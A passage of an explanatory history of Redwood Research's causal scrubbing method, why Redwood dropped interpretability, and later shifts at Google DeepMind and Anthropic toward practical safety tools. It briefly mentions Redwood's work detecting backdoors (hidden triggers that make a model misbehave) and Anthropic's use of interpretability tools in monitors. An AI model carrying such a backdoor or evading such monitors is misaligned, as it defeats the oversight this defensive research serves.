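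Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation, so causal scrubbing wasn't redundant. But researchers who wanted to test features could already use causal abstraction, which was backed by a series of papers and which Mueller and colleagues later chose for their benchmark. Competition from causal abstraction is therefore a plausible reason for the low uptake, though nobody in these exchanges reported choosing between the methods on this basis.

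Redwood stopped working on causal scrubbing within months, which probably also limited its adoption. A new method usually needs someone to maintain the software, write the paper and help early users, and Redwood's researchers were best placed to do this.

### Why Redwood stopped

Redwood started its interpretability research in late 2021, after Anthropic shared some unpublished work. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, the team was trying to define what it means for an explanation to represent a model accurately. By late 2022, it had a way to score explanations and had applied it to several that people had proposed. Shlegeris recalled that the scores were "pretty unimpressive" and "kind of shook us a little".

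Shlegeris dated the change of mind to about December 2022, when Redwood published the method. During a week-long break in the training programme, Shlegeris wondered whether mechanistic interpretability was worth so much effort and became increasingly sceptical. Greenblatt remembered being much more pessimistic even before REMIX began. Greenblatt felt that earlier papers had implied more understanding than their authors had, but acknowledged that Redwood might not have read them carefully enough.

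The scores were one of several reasons. Greenblatt's work on "is" and "was" had left both of them thinking that what models do is complicated and messy. They also listed problems that might require access to a model's internals, and for most of these, the best first project did not involve explanations a person could understand.

In one of the projects that followed, Redwood tried to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) while the model was running. It first tried complicated methods that drew partly on ideas from causal scrubbing. Simple baselines did better, and Greenblatt thought the team had taken too long to discover this. In early 2023, Redwood put more emphasis on trying the simplest method first and on finding problems where access to a model's internals gave a clear advantage.

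In a review of the post, Shlegeris considered the negative results its core contribution and said they helped convince Redwood to stop. Shlegeris was glad of that, and wished Redwood had never tried to produce faithful explanations. In the podcast, Greenblatt suggested that Redwood should "not do interpretability", and Shlegeris agreed. Shlegeris would rather have spent the time thinking about how AI development was likely to go and what safety plans it would require.

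They also criticised their own research approach. Shlegeris thought they should have run many simple experiments, like biologists with the first microscope looking at whatever they could find. Greenblatt said they had focused too much on "one method to rule them all". On this view, low scores were a reason to doubt the explanations, but some of the disappointment came from choosing such an ambitious project. The podcast was recorded more than two years after the events.

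### Later changes of direction

Other interpretability teams have since moved towards more practical goals. Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued for this in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025. Nanda had once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully but by then saw interpretability as one useful tool among many for AI safety. In the interview, this change is summarised as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

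Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that the team would put less effort into explaining networks completely and more into safety work that could be useful within 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

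These changes resemble Redwood's in 2023, but neither account attributes them to causal scrubbing, and Shlegeris thought its negative results had not much influenced other people's work. Redwood largely left the field, while Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept their interpretability teams and changed what they worked on. Greenblatt's preference had moved in a similar direction to Anthropic's. In the podcast, Greenblatt described training a decoder to read a model's high-level reasoning as more direct than working out its mechanisms piece by piece.
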